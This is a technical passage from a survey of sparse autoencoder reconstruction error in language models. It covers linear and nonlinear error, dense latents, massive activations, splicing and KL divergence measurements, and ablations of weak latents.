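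Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial Gaussian noise to test whether noise could explain the similar constant in their own SAEs. According to the survey, the error scaled as the number of latents to the power −0.04, compared with −0.26 for activations from GPT-2 small. At those rates, a dictionary 64 times as large would remove about 15% of the error on noise and 66% on the real activations, leaving aside any constant term. So noise in the activations would look like a floor on the error.

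However, the floor depends on the number of active latents (L0), and the nonlinear FVU fell as L0 rose. One would expect this if much of the nonlinear error came from learned features whose activations were too weak to be kept, because raising L0 keeps more of them, while widening the dictionary at the same L0 does not. But extra active latents improve almost any fit, and SAEs trained with different L0 also learn different directions, so the pattern does not show that discarded weak activations are the cause.

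The third regression compares two SAEs for the same layer. It uses a single number c to predict the larger one's error from the smaller one's:

c‖x − x̂_small‖² ≈ ‖x − x̂_large‖²

The predictions were good for all pairs of SAEs tested in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but they got worse as the difference in size grew. So larger SAEs mostly have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. The linear error also shrank with width on individual tokens, while the nonlinear error hardly changed. Adding the length of the smaller SAE's nonlinear error to the regression reduced the unexplained variance by up to 5%.

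### How the linear and nonlinear error differ

The split would be useful if the two parts contained different things. Engels and colleagues first repeated the length regression on each part and found that the length of the nonlinear error was harder to predict. They take this as a sign that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features. But the comparison favours the linear error, Bx, by construction. If x is a sum of features, then Bx is a sum of the same features with the same strengths in new directions, so its length should be about as predictable as x's.

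They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. The two parts were about equal in size for this SAE. After roughly 100 million tokens, the SAE trained on the linear error had an FVU of 0.54, and the one trained on the nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59. Both are poor reconstructions, and the difference is small.

The 0.59 is some evidence that the nonlinear error has structure. The new SAE explained 41% of the variance in that error. If it was the same size as the original, with about 60 of 16,384 latents active, then picking the 60 best-matching directions would have explained roughly 15% of the variance in noise spread evenly over all 3,584 dimensions, by a rough calculation. Noise concentrated in fewer dimensions would be easier to fit, so the comparison rules out only evenly spread noise.

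The latents of the two new SAEs differed in interpretability by a similar amount, which is again a difference of degree. Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 1,000 latents per SAE, based on text that strongly activated the latent, then used the explanation to predict where else the latent would be active. The predictions were about 5 percentage points more accurate for the linear error's SAE than for the other, for both weak and strong activations.

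To test whether the model depends on either part of the error, the researchers replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction plus only the linear error or only the nonlinear error. They used the Gemma 2 9B SAEs in layer 20 with an L0 near 60 or about 16,000 latents. Restoring either part reversed a share of the increase in loss roughly proportional to that part's size, though the linear error perhaps did slightly better than its size predicted. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's loss. However, the result would be the same if the model simply got worse as its activations moved further from the originals, whatever the difference consisted of. Because each part was restored as a whole, the experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of sub-threshold activity.

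Some of the nonlinear error can also be traced to earlier computation. SAE reconstructions of the preceding components, such as the attention output, linearly predicted 4–14% of this error.

### Where sub-threshold activity falls in the error model

Engels and colleagues interpret these results with their model of introduced error, absent features and a dense component. The paper's sign for introduced error is the reverse of the one in the formula given earlier, and is inconsistent with defining error as the activation minus the reconstruction. For a learned feature at strength 0.3 that the SAE sets to zero, the correct term wy − ŵŷ is 0.3y, the feature at its true strength. Despite the name "introduced error", the SAE has only left something out here. If the dictionary had no latent for the feature, the same vector would count as an absent feature instead. So even if the nonlinear error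 were entirely introduced error, its content would not necessarily be an artefact of the SAE.

To link the two parts of the error to the model, the paper assumes that no linear map of x can predict any of the introduced error. The linear error would then consist of absent features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error would be mostly introduced error. Engels and colleagues call this assumption reasonable because an SAE is a nonlinear function, but they note that if it fails, their method underestimates introduced error and overestimates the dense component.

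Linear prediction from x can fail badly for sub-threshold activity. The following calculation shows this for an idealised case and is not a published measurement. One latent has a direction perpendicular to all others and a cut-off of 0.5. Its feature is present on 10% of tokens, either weakly (0.3) or strongly (2.0). The SAE reconstructs the strong activations exactly and sets the weak ones to zero, so the error along this direction is 0.3 on the weak tokens and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the share of this error's variance that the best linear prediction from x captures.

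| Tokens with the feature at 0.3 | Tokens with the feature at 2.0 | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.66 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.01 |

If the feature never reaches the cut-off, its error is a linear function of the activation, so all of it counts as linear error. If the feature is often strong, a linear map can't predict both a large error at 0.3 and none at 2.0, so nearly all of the error counts as nonlinear. Correlations between features can make the error more predictable. If a weak "garden" always accompanies a strong "shovel", the map can predict the missing "garden" from the "shovel" direction. Shrinkage is also predictable when it lowers a latent by a fixed proportion. Sub-threshold activity can therefore appear in either part of the error, and the size of neither part measures it.

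### Checking the method on artificial activations

Engels and colleagues checked their estimates on activations whose composition they knew. They passed a Gemma Scope SAE's reconstructions back through the SAE as if they were the model's activations. To imitate absent features, they masked some of the latents. They added Gaussian noise to the input to represent the dense component, and to the output to represent introduced error. The estimated dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. The correlations between each estimate and the other noise were only 0.10 and 0.14.

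This shows that the method can tell the two kinds of noise apart, but it does not test the assumption. Gaussian noise added to the output is unrelated to x, so no linear map of x could predict it. The artificial activations also consisted only of latents that had passed the original SAE's threshold, so they contained none of the weak features that the SAE had set to zero.

The method failed on a second set of artificial activations, made from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions with about 100 active at a time. The simulated SAE reconstructed some features perfectly and missed the others, without any noise, so the nonlinear FVU should have been zero however many features were missing. But when Engels and colleagues varied that number, the variance explained formed a parabola, with the worst result in the middle. They consider random directions a poor imitation of real activations,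 and other researchers have found the same.

The parabola arises because the nonlinear error comes entirely from the SAE's own output. The SAE's error is x − x̂, where x is the activation and x̂ is the reconstruction. A linear map can predict x from itself perfectly, so any error it fails to predict must come from x̂. The nonlinear error is therefore exactly the part of x̂ that is not a linear function of x, with its sign reversed. This also explains why the reconstruction linearly predicts 50% of the nonlinear error, a finding that Engels and colleagues themselves warn may be misleading.

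In the random case, suppose the reconstructed and missing features vary independently and are spread over the dimensions in the same way. If the reconstructed features account for a share p of the variance, the best linear prediction of x̂ is px, which leaves p(1 − p) of the total variance unexplained. This gives the parabola, which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. With p = 0.8, the SAE misses 20% of the variance. The regression would count 16 of those 20 percentage points as nonlinear, even though the error consists entirely of linear features that have no latent.

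Real features are probably easier to separate than random directions, since the method worked on those built from Gemma Scope latents. But a linear feature can end up in the "nonlinear error" because it overlaps with others, the SAE has no latent for it, or it was below the cut-off, so the term does not mean that the model stores something nonlinearly.

### How the results change with other SAEs and measures

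O'Neill and colleagues repeated the three measurements of error length, error vector and nonlinear FVU with SAEs trained only on medical text, about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (some 50 million tokens). They compared the results with Gemma Scope in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more of the variance. The length and vector of their errors were less predictable from the activation, and their nonlinear FVU was higher.

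The smaller linear error supports the view that linear error contains many unlearned features, since an SAE trained on a narrower subject has more latents for each topic. The higher nonlinear FVU is harder to reconcile with a fixed floor, because the floor depends on the training text as well as the model and L0. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as fundamentally nonlinear, but for the reasons above, the regression cannot establish that.

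The size of the floor also depends on how one counts variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models, most of which have extremely large activations in a few dimensions at certain tokens. As a result, the first principal component accounts for 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so their FVU looks very good. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

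Dividing the FVU by the share of variance outside the first component corrects for this. In Gemma 2 9B that share was 30%, so the fitted floor of 0.186 would become 0.62. The true correction may be smaller, because the large values are often concentrated at the start of a text, and Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding only the first token reduced the component's share from 97% to 3%. The regressions on the error vector are hardly affected, because less than 0.3% of the error lay along this component. But an SAE that leaves only a fifth of the variance unexplained can still miss a much larger share of it in the directions that distinguish one text from another.

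### Structure that an optimal dictionary leaves behind

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) proves that a well-trained dictionary with an L1 penalty can still leave a structured error. When the loss is the squared error plus 2λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, adding another latent cannot improve the solution if no token's error is longer than λ. An activation within λ of the decoder's bias need not switch on any latent. If it switches on none, its error is the activation minus a constant, which has all the structure of the activation.

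The penalty also affects which features a dictionary can leave out. An existing latent could represent part of a missing feature by becoming more or less active along with it. But activations can't be negative, so the latent would have to be slightly active even where it used to be off, which increases the penalty. A feature that varies widely while the latents are off can therefore stay in the error. If "labrador" occurs only where "dog" is active, there is no extra penalty, and the optimal "dog" latent tilts to include some of the "labrador" direction. A larger λ allows more structure to remain in the error.

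These results assume an ideal encoder and an L1 penalty, so they do not apply directly to the JumpReLU SAEs in Gemma Scope. But they show that the error can contain regularities even when the dictionary is optimal for its training objective.

### Signals that are almost always present

Engels and colleagues guess that activations have a dense component that no sparse list can capture. Dense latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and sometimes on half of them, are better evidence that models carry signals on most tokens. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were artifacts of training. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests this by deleting the directions of all the dense latents from the activations in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and then training a new SAE, which learned almost no dense latents. Deleting the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents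 had no such effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the activations.

Most of these latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE latent's activation can't be negative, so a quantity that varies around a middle value needs one latent for values above the middle and another for values below it. Dorrell derives this for an L1 dictionary and a single quantity. When the L1 penalty is small, the best solution uses one latent if the quantity is above its minimum less than half the time, and two opposite latents otherwise.

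Some of these pairs have a clear function. Certain latents track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or passage. One pair in layer 25 correlates strongly with the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing its direction from the activation made the model more certain, and the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held fixed the normalisation step that rescales the activation. The model apparently uses this direction to adjust its confidence. However, the researchers explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

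Delisle and Tan found that SAEs can also represent a real dense signal in an arbitrary way. In most of their models, several dozen latents each covered a little of the first principal component. When they retrained the SAE from a different starting point, it split the same component among almost entirely different latents. Gemma 2 2B was partly an exception, because two latents aligned closely with the component in every run. This fits the finding in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that one pair of opposite latents reconstructs most of the component.

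The error includes the values of dense latents that fall below the cut-off. The usual argument for a cut-off, that a weak activation is a doubtful sign that a feature is present, is weakest for these latents. Suppose a direction tracks position on a scale from −1 to 1, and two latents represent it, one for each sign, each with a cut-off of 0.5. Both latents are then zero for every position between −0.5 and 0.5, so a reading of 0.3 is lost even though it is an ordinary value on the scale.

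When the researchers looked for position latents, they correlated position with the activation's projection onto each latent's direction rather than with the latent's thresholded output, because they thought the direction might carry position information even when the projection is below the threshold. They did not compare the two, so how much position information the threshold removes is still unknown.

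## Measuring what the model loses when the error is removed

To test whether the model depends on the SAE error, researchers usually replace one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for the whole error, not just its sub-threshold part.

### Cross-entropy, loss recovered and KL divergence

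A language model's cross-entropy loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over many tokens and report how much it rises when they splice in the SAE. Many papers turn the rise into a percentage, the loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss after deletion − normal loss)

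Deletion here means replacing the activation with zeros. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the SAE and to 13 after deletion, the loss recovered is 1 − 1/11, or 91%. But a rise from 2 to 3 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5.0%. The percentage looks good because it compares the SAE with a model that can barely predict the text. Anders and Bloom (2024), in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*, call deletion a generous baseline. They say good SAEs recover 80 to 99% of the loss, but a model at 80% performs like a much smaller one.

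Delisle and Tan measured a loss of 2.97 for Pythia-6.9B on their validation text, which rose to 3.20 when they spliced a TopK SAE with 64 active latents into its middle layer. Pythia-1.4B, a model from the same family with about a fifth of the parameters, had a loss of 3.19 without any SAE, so a single splice eliminated the larger model's whole advantage. If deleting the activations had raised the loss to 13, the same splice would have scored 98% loss recovered. These SAEs were fairly small and trained on only 5 million activations, so better ones would presumably do less damage.

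Cross-entropy considers only the token that came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two complete sets of predictions. If the original model gives token i the probability pᵢ and the spliced model gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is zero only if the predictions are identical. Suppose the original model gives the correct token 0.2 and two wrong tokens 0.7 and 0.1, and the spliced model swaps the two wrong ones. The loss on this token is unchanged, so the loss recovered is 100%, but the KL divergence is 1.17. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, prefers KL for this reason. A reader of Gurnee's post objected that changes among wrong tokens may be noise that nobody needs to explain. Gurnee answered that KL weights each token by its original probability, so it mostly ignores changes to tokens that the model already considered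 unlikely.

Neither measure shows which abilities suffer. Anders and Bloom spliced SAEs into GPT-2 small, one layer at a time, and tested it on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a benchmark in which the model must predict a passage's last word. The original model got 26.6% right. Splicing at early layers lowered accuracy only a little, and splicing at late layers lowered it more. Loss did not fully account for the drop, since layers 10 and 11 had about the same loss but accuracy was lower at layer 11.

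On a second benchmark, the Children's Book Test, splicing in early-layer SAEs reduced accuracy from 41.9% to about zero, while late-layer SAEs reduced it to around two thirds of its original level. The prompts were longer than the 128-token sequences used to train the SAEs. On such text the SAEs reconstructed activations badly and activated too many latents, so a large drop in accuracy from splicing can reflect a mismatch with the training data as well as information that the SAE always discards.

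### Gurnee's comparison with random changes

Any change to an activation is likely to do some harm, so a higher loss alone does not show that the SAE error contained anything special. In March 2024, Gurnee compared replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction to moving it the same distance in a random direction, for each of 2 million tokens. Joseph Bloom had trained the SAEs with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running activation vector that each layer reads and adds to.

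The reconstruction raised KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random change did, depending on the layer, and raised the loss two to four times as much. The whole distribution of KL values shifted, so a few tokens with extreme values did not explain the gap.

SAE errors on neighbouring tokens might resemble one another and add up, whereas independent noise would partly cancel. To check this, Gurnee changed only the 32nd token in each of 16,000 passages and tracked the predictions for the next 16 tokens. The total damage was smaller, but the reconstruction's KL at the changed token was still more than twice that of the random change. The same was true at the next token in every layer except the last.

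Gurnee also tested whether shrinkage explained the reconstruction's KL. Shortening the original activation to the reconstruction's length, while keeping its direction, produced a KL of almost zero. Stretching the reconstruction to the original length made the KL slightly worse.

These controls rule out the explanation that every latent shrinks by the same proportion, but an L1 penalty shrinks weaker latents by a larger proportion. For example, if two perpendicular latents have true strengths of 2.0 and 0.6, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 from each, the SAE gives them strengths of 1.5 and 0.1. Restoring the vector's overall length raises these to about 2.08 and 0.14, so the weaker latent still has less than a quarter of its true strength. In the discussion under the post, Gurnee agreed that the controls test only uniform shrinkage and that uneven shrinkage might matter more. The experiment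 therefore doesn't show how much of the gap comes from latents that stayed active at the wrong strength.

The gap also varied widely between tokens. For single tokens in layer 6, Gurnee compared the reconstruction with 500 random changes. Many reconstructions did about as much damage as the average random change, while many did far more. The gap was no larger for rare tokens than for common ones, but a token with a large gap in one layer tended to have a large gap in others. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads instead of the residual stream, the reconstruction's KL was only 0.9 to 1.7 times that of the random change, and more of the difference came from length.

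### Why isotropic noise is a weak comparison

Gurnee's random changes were isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and Gurnee warned that this could make the comparison misleading. In the post's example, activations occupy only 500 of 1,000 dimensions, and changes in the other 500 have little effect on the model. Half of the random change's squared length then falls in those other 500, while the SAE error lies almost entirely in the 500 that activations occupy.

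For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change. In this idealised case, the SAE error would have twice the KL of noise of equal length, even if the error contained nothing unusual. If changes in 45% of dimensions affected the model equally and changes in the rest had no effect, the ratio would be 2.2. At 22%, it would be 4.5. Uneven sensitivity could therefore account for all of Gurnee's gap.

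In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) used more realistic noise. They drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, so the noise varied most in the directions where real activations do. They moved real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small either towards these random points or towards activations from unrelated text. Isotropic changes had far less effect than either. Moving towards another real activation affected the output at a shorter distance than moving towards a random point, which seemed to show that the model is especially sensitive to directions built from its own features.

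Moving an activation x towards a target t also removes part of x. A step covering 30% of the distance gives 0.7x + 0.3t, which weakens every feature of the original by 30%. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by adding the difference between two other activations, t₁ − t₂, to x. They made one version with real activations and another with random ones of matching covariance. In layer 6, over about 2 million tokens, directions that subtracted part of x did more damage than those that did not. Without this subtraction, real and covariance-matched random directions had almost the same effect. Heimersheim and Mendel's post now includes a note of reduced confidence in its result on sensitive directions.

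Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment with the new baselines. They confirmed that SAE reconstructions do much more damage than isotropic changes of equal length. But the damage from changes along t₁ − t₂ was generally close to the damage from reconstructions, and nearly equal to it in layer 6 for SAEs with a range of L0 values. They conclude that the errors are not pathologically harmful by this standard, although the comparison varied considerably between layers and they do not explain why.

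This weakens Gurnee's claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size, at least in GPT-2 small. The errors are still harmful, because the realistic baseline also damages the model. Adding t₁ − t₂ introduces features from unrelated text, including some with negative strengths, whereas splicing mostly removes features that belonged there. Both changes can produce the same KL, so the baseline is a good test of whether the error is abnormally harmful but a poor test of whether it contains information the model needs.

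### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel's other finding has held up better. They rotated real activations in random directions while keeping their length constant, and the KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its length. When they started from a random point with realistic mean and covariance, the output began to change immediately. Real activations thus seem to lie on plateaus, where moderate changes have little effect on the output.

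They suggest that the model suppresses noise. Features stored in superposition constantly interfere with each other slightly, so the network may ignore small changes in any one feature, much as negative biases filtered out small interference in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks. A random change of length 10 in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions typically has a component of 10/√768, or 0.36, along any given feature's direction. An error of the same length spread evenly over 60 perpendicular feature directions has a component of 10/√60, or 1.29, along each. If later layers ignored changes below 0.5, they would filter out the random change but not the error.

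A commenter on Gurnee's post used this reasoning to defend SAEs. An SAE that has learned the right directions but gets their strengths slightly wrong will make errors along exactly those directions, and these should hurt the model more than spread-out noise. The large KL would then be a sign that the dictionary is good. Gurnee found the argument sensible but pointed out that, if it were right, every reconstruction should have a large KL, and many did no more damage than noise. Another reader offered a less favorable explanation, that the SAE leaves out some features completely, which would also concentrate the error along directions the model uses.

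Part of each plateau may come from the formula for KL. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found that KL rises slowly and then steeply even for changes made to the activation right before the model's output, where no later layer can suppress them. The paper's preferred measure is how far the final layer's activation moves, and that curve begins with a gentle slope, not a flat region. *Characterizing Stable Regions in the Residual Stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that as activations move gradually from one prompt's to another's, they pass through large regions in which the output hardly changes, with sharp boundaries between them. Untrained models had no such regions, and the boundaries sharpened with training and model size, so models learn these regions. The path between two prompts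 typically crossed one boundary, yet hundreds or thousands of neurons' gates switched sign along the way, so the stability can't come simply from each neuron staying on one side of its threshold.

Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations by combining realistic numbers of SAE latents at realistic strengths. The plateaus around these were less pronounced than around real activations, even when the combinations imitated the usual angles between latents. Further tests indicated that reconstruction error, which includes the faint activity that SAEs discard, contributed very little to this difference. The more likely cause is that the combinations of active latents were wrong.

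A newer study tests directly whether networks favour feature directions when they suppress noise. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations in an early layer towards a chosen direction until the effect near the output passed a set level. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of the two. If u and v are the amounts of change along each direction, and u₁ and v₁ are the amounts needed when using one direction alone, the combinations that just reach the level satisfy approximately

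(u/u₁)ᵖ + (v/v₁)ᵖ = 1

If the model responds only to the overall size of a change, p is 2, and an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has the same effect as a change of the same length along either one. If each direction has a completely independent threshold, p is infinite, and the mixture has to be 41% longer to have that effect.

In Gemma 2 9B, p averaged 2.42 for directions taken from pairs of prompts that differed in one concept, such as gender, and 2.28 for the directions of very active SAE latents. It averaged 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between unrelated activations. The result for concept directions also held in five other models. Feature directions appear privileged, but the effect is small. At 2.42, an even mixture has to be only 6% longer than a change along one direction, and at 2.28 only 4%.

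As a rough calculation, suppose the formula extends from two directions to 768 perpendicular and equally sensitive ones, and KL grows with the square of the change. With p at 2.28, an SAE error spread over 60 of those directions would increase KL about 1.4 times as much as evenly spread noise of the same length, well short of Gurnee's 2.2 to 4.5. However, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim expect their estimates of p to be too low, because slightly wrong directions pull p towards 2. In a toy network whose true features they knew, p was between 3 and 3.4, which gives ratios of 2.3 to 2.9 in the same calculation. Noise suppression could therefore explain a little or a good part of Gurnee's gap, depending on p.

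They are also cautious about the mechanism. The model may have learned a general robustness unrelated to superposition, or it may pull unusual activations back towards the region where normal ones lie. In preliminary searches, they found directions with a high p that did not otherwise behave like features.

### Equal errors with different contents

Whether the weak activations that SAEs discard matter to the model depends on what the later layers compute from them. Suppose an SAE sets 100 perpendicular latents to zero, each with a true strength of 0.3. The resulting error has a length of 3, the same as the error from omitting a single feature at strength 3. If the later layers ignore any change below 0.5 in a feature's strength, removing the 100 weak features has no effect, while removing the strong one may do serious harm. But if a later neuron adds up the strengths of all the features,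 each with a weight of 1, removing the weak features lowers its input by 30, while removing the strong one lowers it by only 3.

Splicing and its random baselines match the length of the error, which is the same in these cases, so a rise in loss is compatible with any division of the damage between weak features, absent features and incorrect strengths. The same problem affects the experiments in which Engels and colleagues restore linear and nonlinear error, because sub-threshold activity can fall into either part. The plateau experiments do not establish a level below which the model ignores changes in a latent. They change the activation as a whole or along a few directions, at sizes far above most SAE cut-offs, and Giglemiani and colleagues leave the search for such a level to future work.

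Lee and Heimersheim moved activations the same distance along the error directions of ordinary SAEs with different L0 values. The errors of SAEs with a lower L0 did more damage. A plausible reason is that a very sparse SAE has to discard strong and important features, while an SAE with more active latents discards mainly minor ones. In that case, the features that even a high-L0 SAE discards would matter less for their size than those that only a low-L0 SAE discards. But SAEs trained with different L0 also learn different directions, so the pattern may be due to worse dictionaries rather than the strength of the discarded features.

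### Explained variance is a poor guide to function

Massive activations put nearly all the variance in the first principal component, so an SAE that reconstructs this component can explain nearly all the variance and still miss much of the rest. Using measurements by Delisle and Tan, the table compares the missing variance, counted with and without the first principal component, with how much the model's performance drops when the SAE is spliced in.

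| Model | Total FVU | FVU outside first component | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.28% | 28.4% | 0.238 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.67% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

The SAE for Gemma-2-9B had 180 times the total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of the SAE for Qwen, yet it increased its model's loss by less. Leaving out the first component makes the comparison more sensible but still not reliable. Pythia's SAE missed a smaller share of the remaining variance than Qwen's but increased loss by twice as much, although the models also differ in how sensitive they are to errors.

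Delisle and Tan then removed the first component from the activations before training the SAE and added it back, unchanged, to the reconstruction. In Qwen, this reduced the FVU outside the component from 33% to 22% and the splicing cost from 0.115 to 0.065. In the other models, the splicing cost fell by only 1 to 11%. Another treatment, whitening, rescales the activations so that no direction dominates. In Qwen, it reduced the error outside the first component by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its original level. An SAE can therefore get much better at reconstructing the part of the activation that varies with the text while its total error, the usual score, gets much worse.

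The first component also affects which latents fall below the cut-off. On the 2% of Qwen's tokens with the largest activations, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active latents pointed partly along the first component, compared with about 27 on ordinary tokens. A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active, so each latent that helps to rebuild this component displaces another. Some of the discarded latents may therefore have been quite strong, and would have stayed active if they had not been displaced. Removing the component makes room for them, but the new SAE also learns different directions, so its improvement over the old SAE does not measure what the old cut-off removed.

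Public SAEs vary in how much this distorts their scores. Delisle and Tan found that the ratio between the two FVUs was typically about 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, a newer collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope. A ratio in that lower range would raise the fitted floor for Gemma 2 9B from 0.186 to at most 0.20, much less than the 0.62 implied by the model's raw variance.

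Training an SAE to preserve the model's predictions can also separate how much variance the error contains from how much it affects the output. These end-to-end SAEs generally have large reconstruction errors but a low KL. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations in the direction of these errors and found that the KL stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose steeply. However, such an SAE may lead the model to the same output through different computations, so a low KL does not prove that the SAE has kept the features the original model used.

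*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split without training on the model's predictions. Much of a later layer's activation is a linear function of an earlier one's, since each layer adds to the activation it receives. The method fits a linear map from one selected layer to the next and trains the second layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To reconstruct the later activation, it applies the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and adds the SAE's output.

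This method was compared with ordinary SAEs at four layers of Pythia-1.4B, using between 40 and 320 active latents per layer. The ordinary SAEs explained more variance at every setting, 82 to 90% compared with 78 to 86%. But when all four layers were replaced and each SAE received the original model's activations as input, the new method always had the lower loss. With 320 latents, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model.

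The advantage was less consistent when each SAE received activations already altered by earlier replacements. The new method then did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active latents, but worse with few. In Gemma 2 9B, tested only with 160 active latents, the new method roughly halved the damage in this setting, from 1.6–2.4 to 0.7–1.1, depending on which layers the researchers replaced.

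Poduval and colleagues conclude that their SAEs keep more of what the model's later computation needs, but the lower loss could have other causes. Each later reconstruction also draws on the latents of earlier layers through the linear maps, so it uses more active latents than an ordinary SAE's reconstruction does. The maps also keep the reconstructions at different layers consistent with one another, while ordinary SAEs make their errors separately. The comparison is good evidence that explained variance can rank two reconstructions in the wrong order, but it does not show which discarded features made the difference.

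## Removing weak activations singly and together

Splicing removes everything an SAE missed, weak or strong. A more selective test keeps the reconstruction and deletes some of its active latents, starting with the weakest. If deleting these barely changes the model's behavior, the even weaker activity below the cut-off may not matter either.

### Comparing weak and strong latents fairly

The researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, sorts the latents active on each token by strength, and divides them into bands. They then set one band to zero, decode the rest, run the model's remaining layers on the result, and measure how much the loss rises compared with the full reconstruction. Repeating this for every band shows how the rise in loss depends on activation strength.

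The damage then has to be scaled by the size of the change in the activation, because deleting a strong latent changes it more than deleting a weak one. The table uses invented losses for two bands of perpendicular latents.

| | 5 latents at strength 4 | 20 latents at strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in loss | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Per latent | 0.16 | 0.005 |
| Per unit of length removed | 0.089 | 0.045 |
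| Per unit of squared length removed | 0.010 | 0.020 |

Removing a weak latent increases KL divergence only 1/32 as much as removing a strong one, but per unit of squared length, removing the weak band increases it twice as much. KL divergence grows with the square of a small change, so dividing by squared length usually gives a fairer comparison.

The effect of deleting weak latents also depends on whether they are deleted one at a time or together. Suppose 50 latents each have a strength of 0.3, and the loss rises by the square of the change in each later neuron's input. If each latent feeds a different neuron with a weight of 1, deleting one raises the loss by 0.09 and deleting all 50 raises it by 4.5, the sum of the single deletions. If all 50 feed the same neuron with that weight, deleting them together lowers its input by 15 and raises the loss by 225, or 50 times the sum. Single deletions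 would also understate the joint effect if later layers suppress small changes.

These results come from activations above the cut-off, so they are only indirect evidence about the ones below it. Activations below the cut-off are more likely to be interference, and removing interference should hurt the model's performance less. In an SAE with an L1 penalty, shrinkage also makes the remaining activations look weaker than they are. JumpReLU thresholds differ between latents, so an activation that is weak for one latent could be far above the cut-off for another.

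### What the ablations found

The fullest graded test seems to be a forum post, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*. It used an L1 SAE on layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped, a very small language model, and tried four ways of deleting the weakest activations:

- the lowest few on each token
- those below a set percentage of the latent's maximum
- those in the latent's lowest percentiles
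- those below one threshold shared by all latents

The shared threshold worked best, which suggests that an activation's absolute size predicts its importance better than its size relative to the latent's usual range. However, this comparison used a different SAE from the post's other results.

With the shared threshold, halving the number of active latents raised the loss by about 0.08, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 8%. According to the post, deleting weak activations that were only noise would increase the reconstruction error but leave the loss unchanged. Both increased, so the weaker half was not just noise. The median activation in one of the post's L1 SAEs was 0.28, so the deleted half was probably below about that level after shrinkage.

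The post does not scale the damage by the length removed or compare it with the damage from random changes of the same size. It also does not refit the remaining latents, and some of the weak ones may have been compensating for shrinkage in the strong ones. A forum comment elsewhere reports, without figures, that deleting small activations increases the loss, though less than deleting large ones does.

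Average loss may hide the cases where weak latents matter most. In another informal experiment, a researcher kept only the k strongest latents in a reconstruction and observed the attention head just after it. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and this one normally attended to "Mary". Keeping three latents was enough for the head to attend to "Mary" over "John", but it took more when "Martha" replaced "John". The obvious explanation is that the strongest latents encode what Mary and Martha share, such as being a woman's name, and weaker ones encode the difference. This is a single anecdote, and the extra latents may have been of medium strength, but it shows how weak activations could matter for fine distinctions without much affecting average loss.

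*Beyond Input Activations* (2025) reports contrary evidence. It ranks latents by influence, using gradients to estimate how much the output would change if a latent's activation changed slightly. In layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct, where about 52 latents are active on a typical token, masking the highest-ranked latents substantially reduced performance, while masking the lowest-ranked, up to half of those active, had a negligible effect. The baseline, which apparently ranks by activation strength alone, showed the same pattern with a smaller difference between masking the top and bottom latents. Strength is therefore a rough guide to influence, and some weak latents probably have more influence than their strength suggests.

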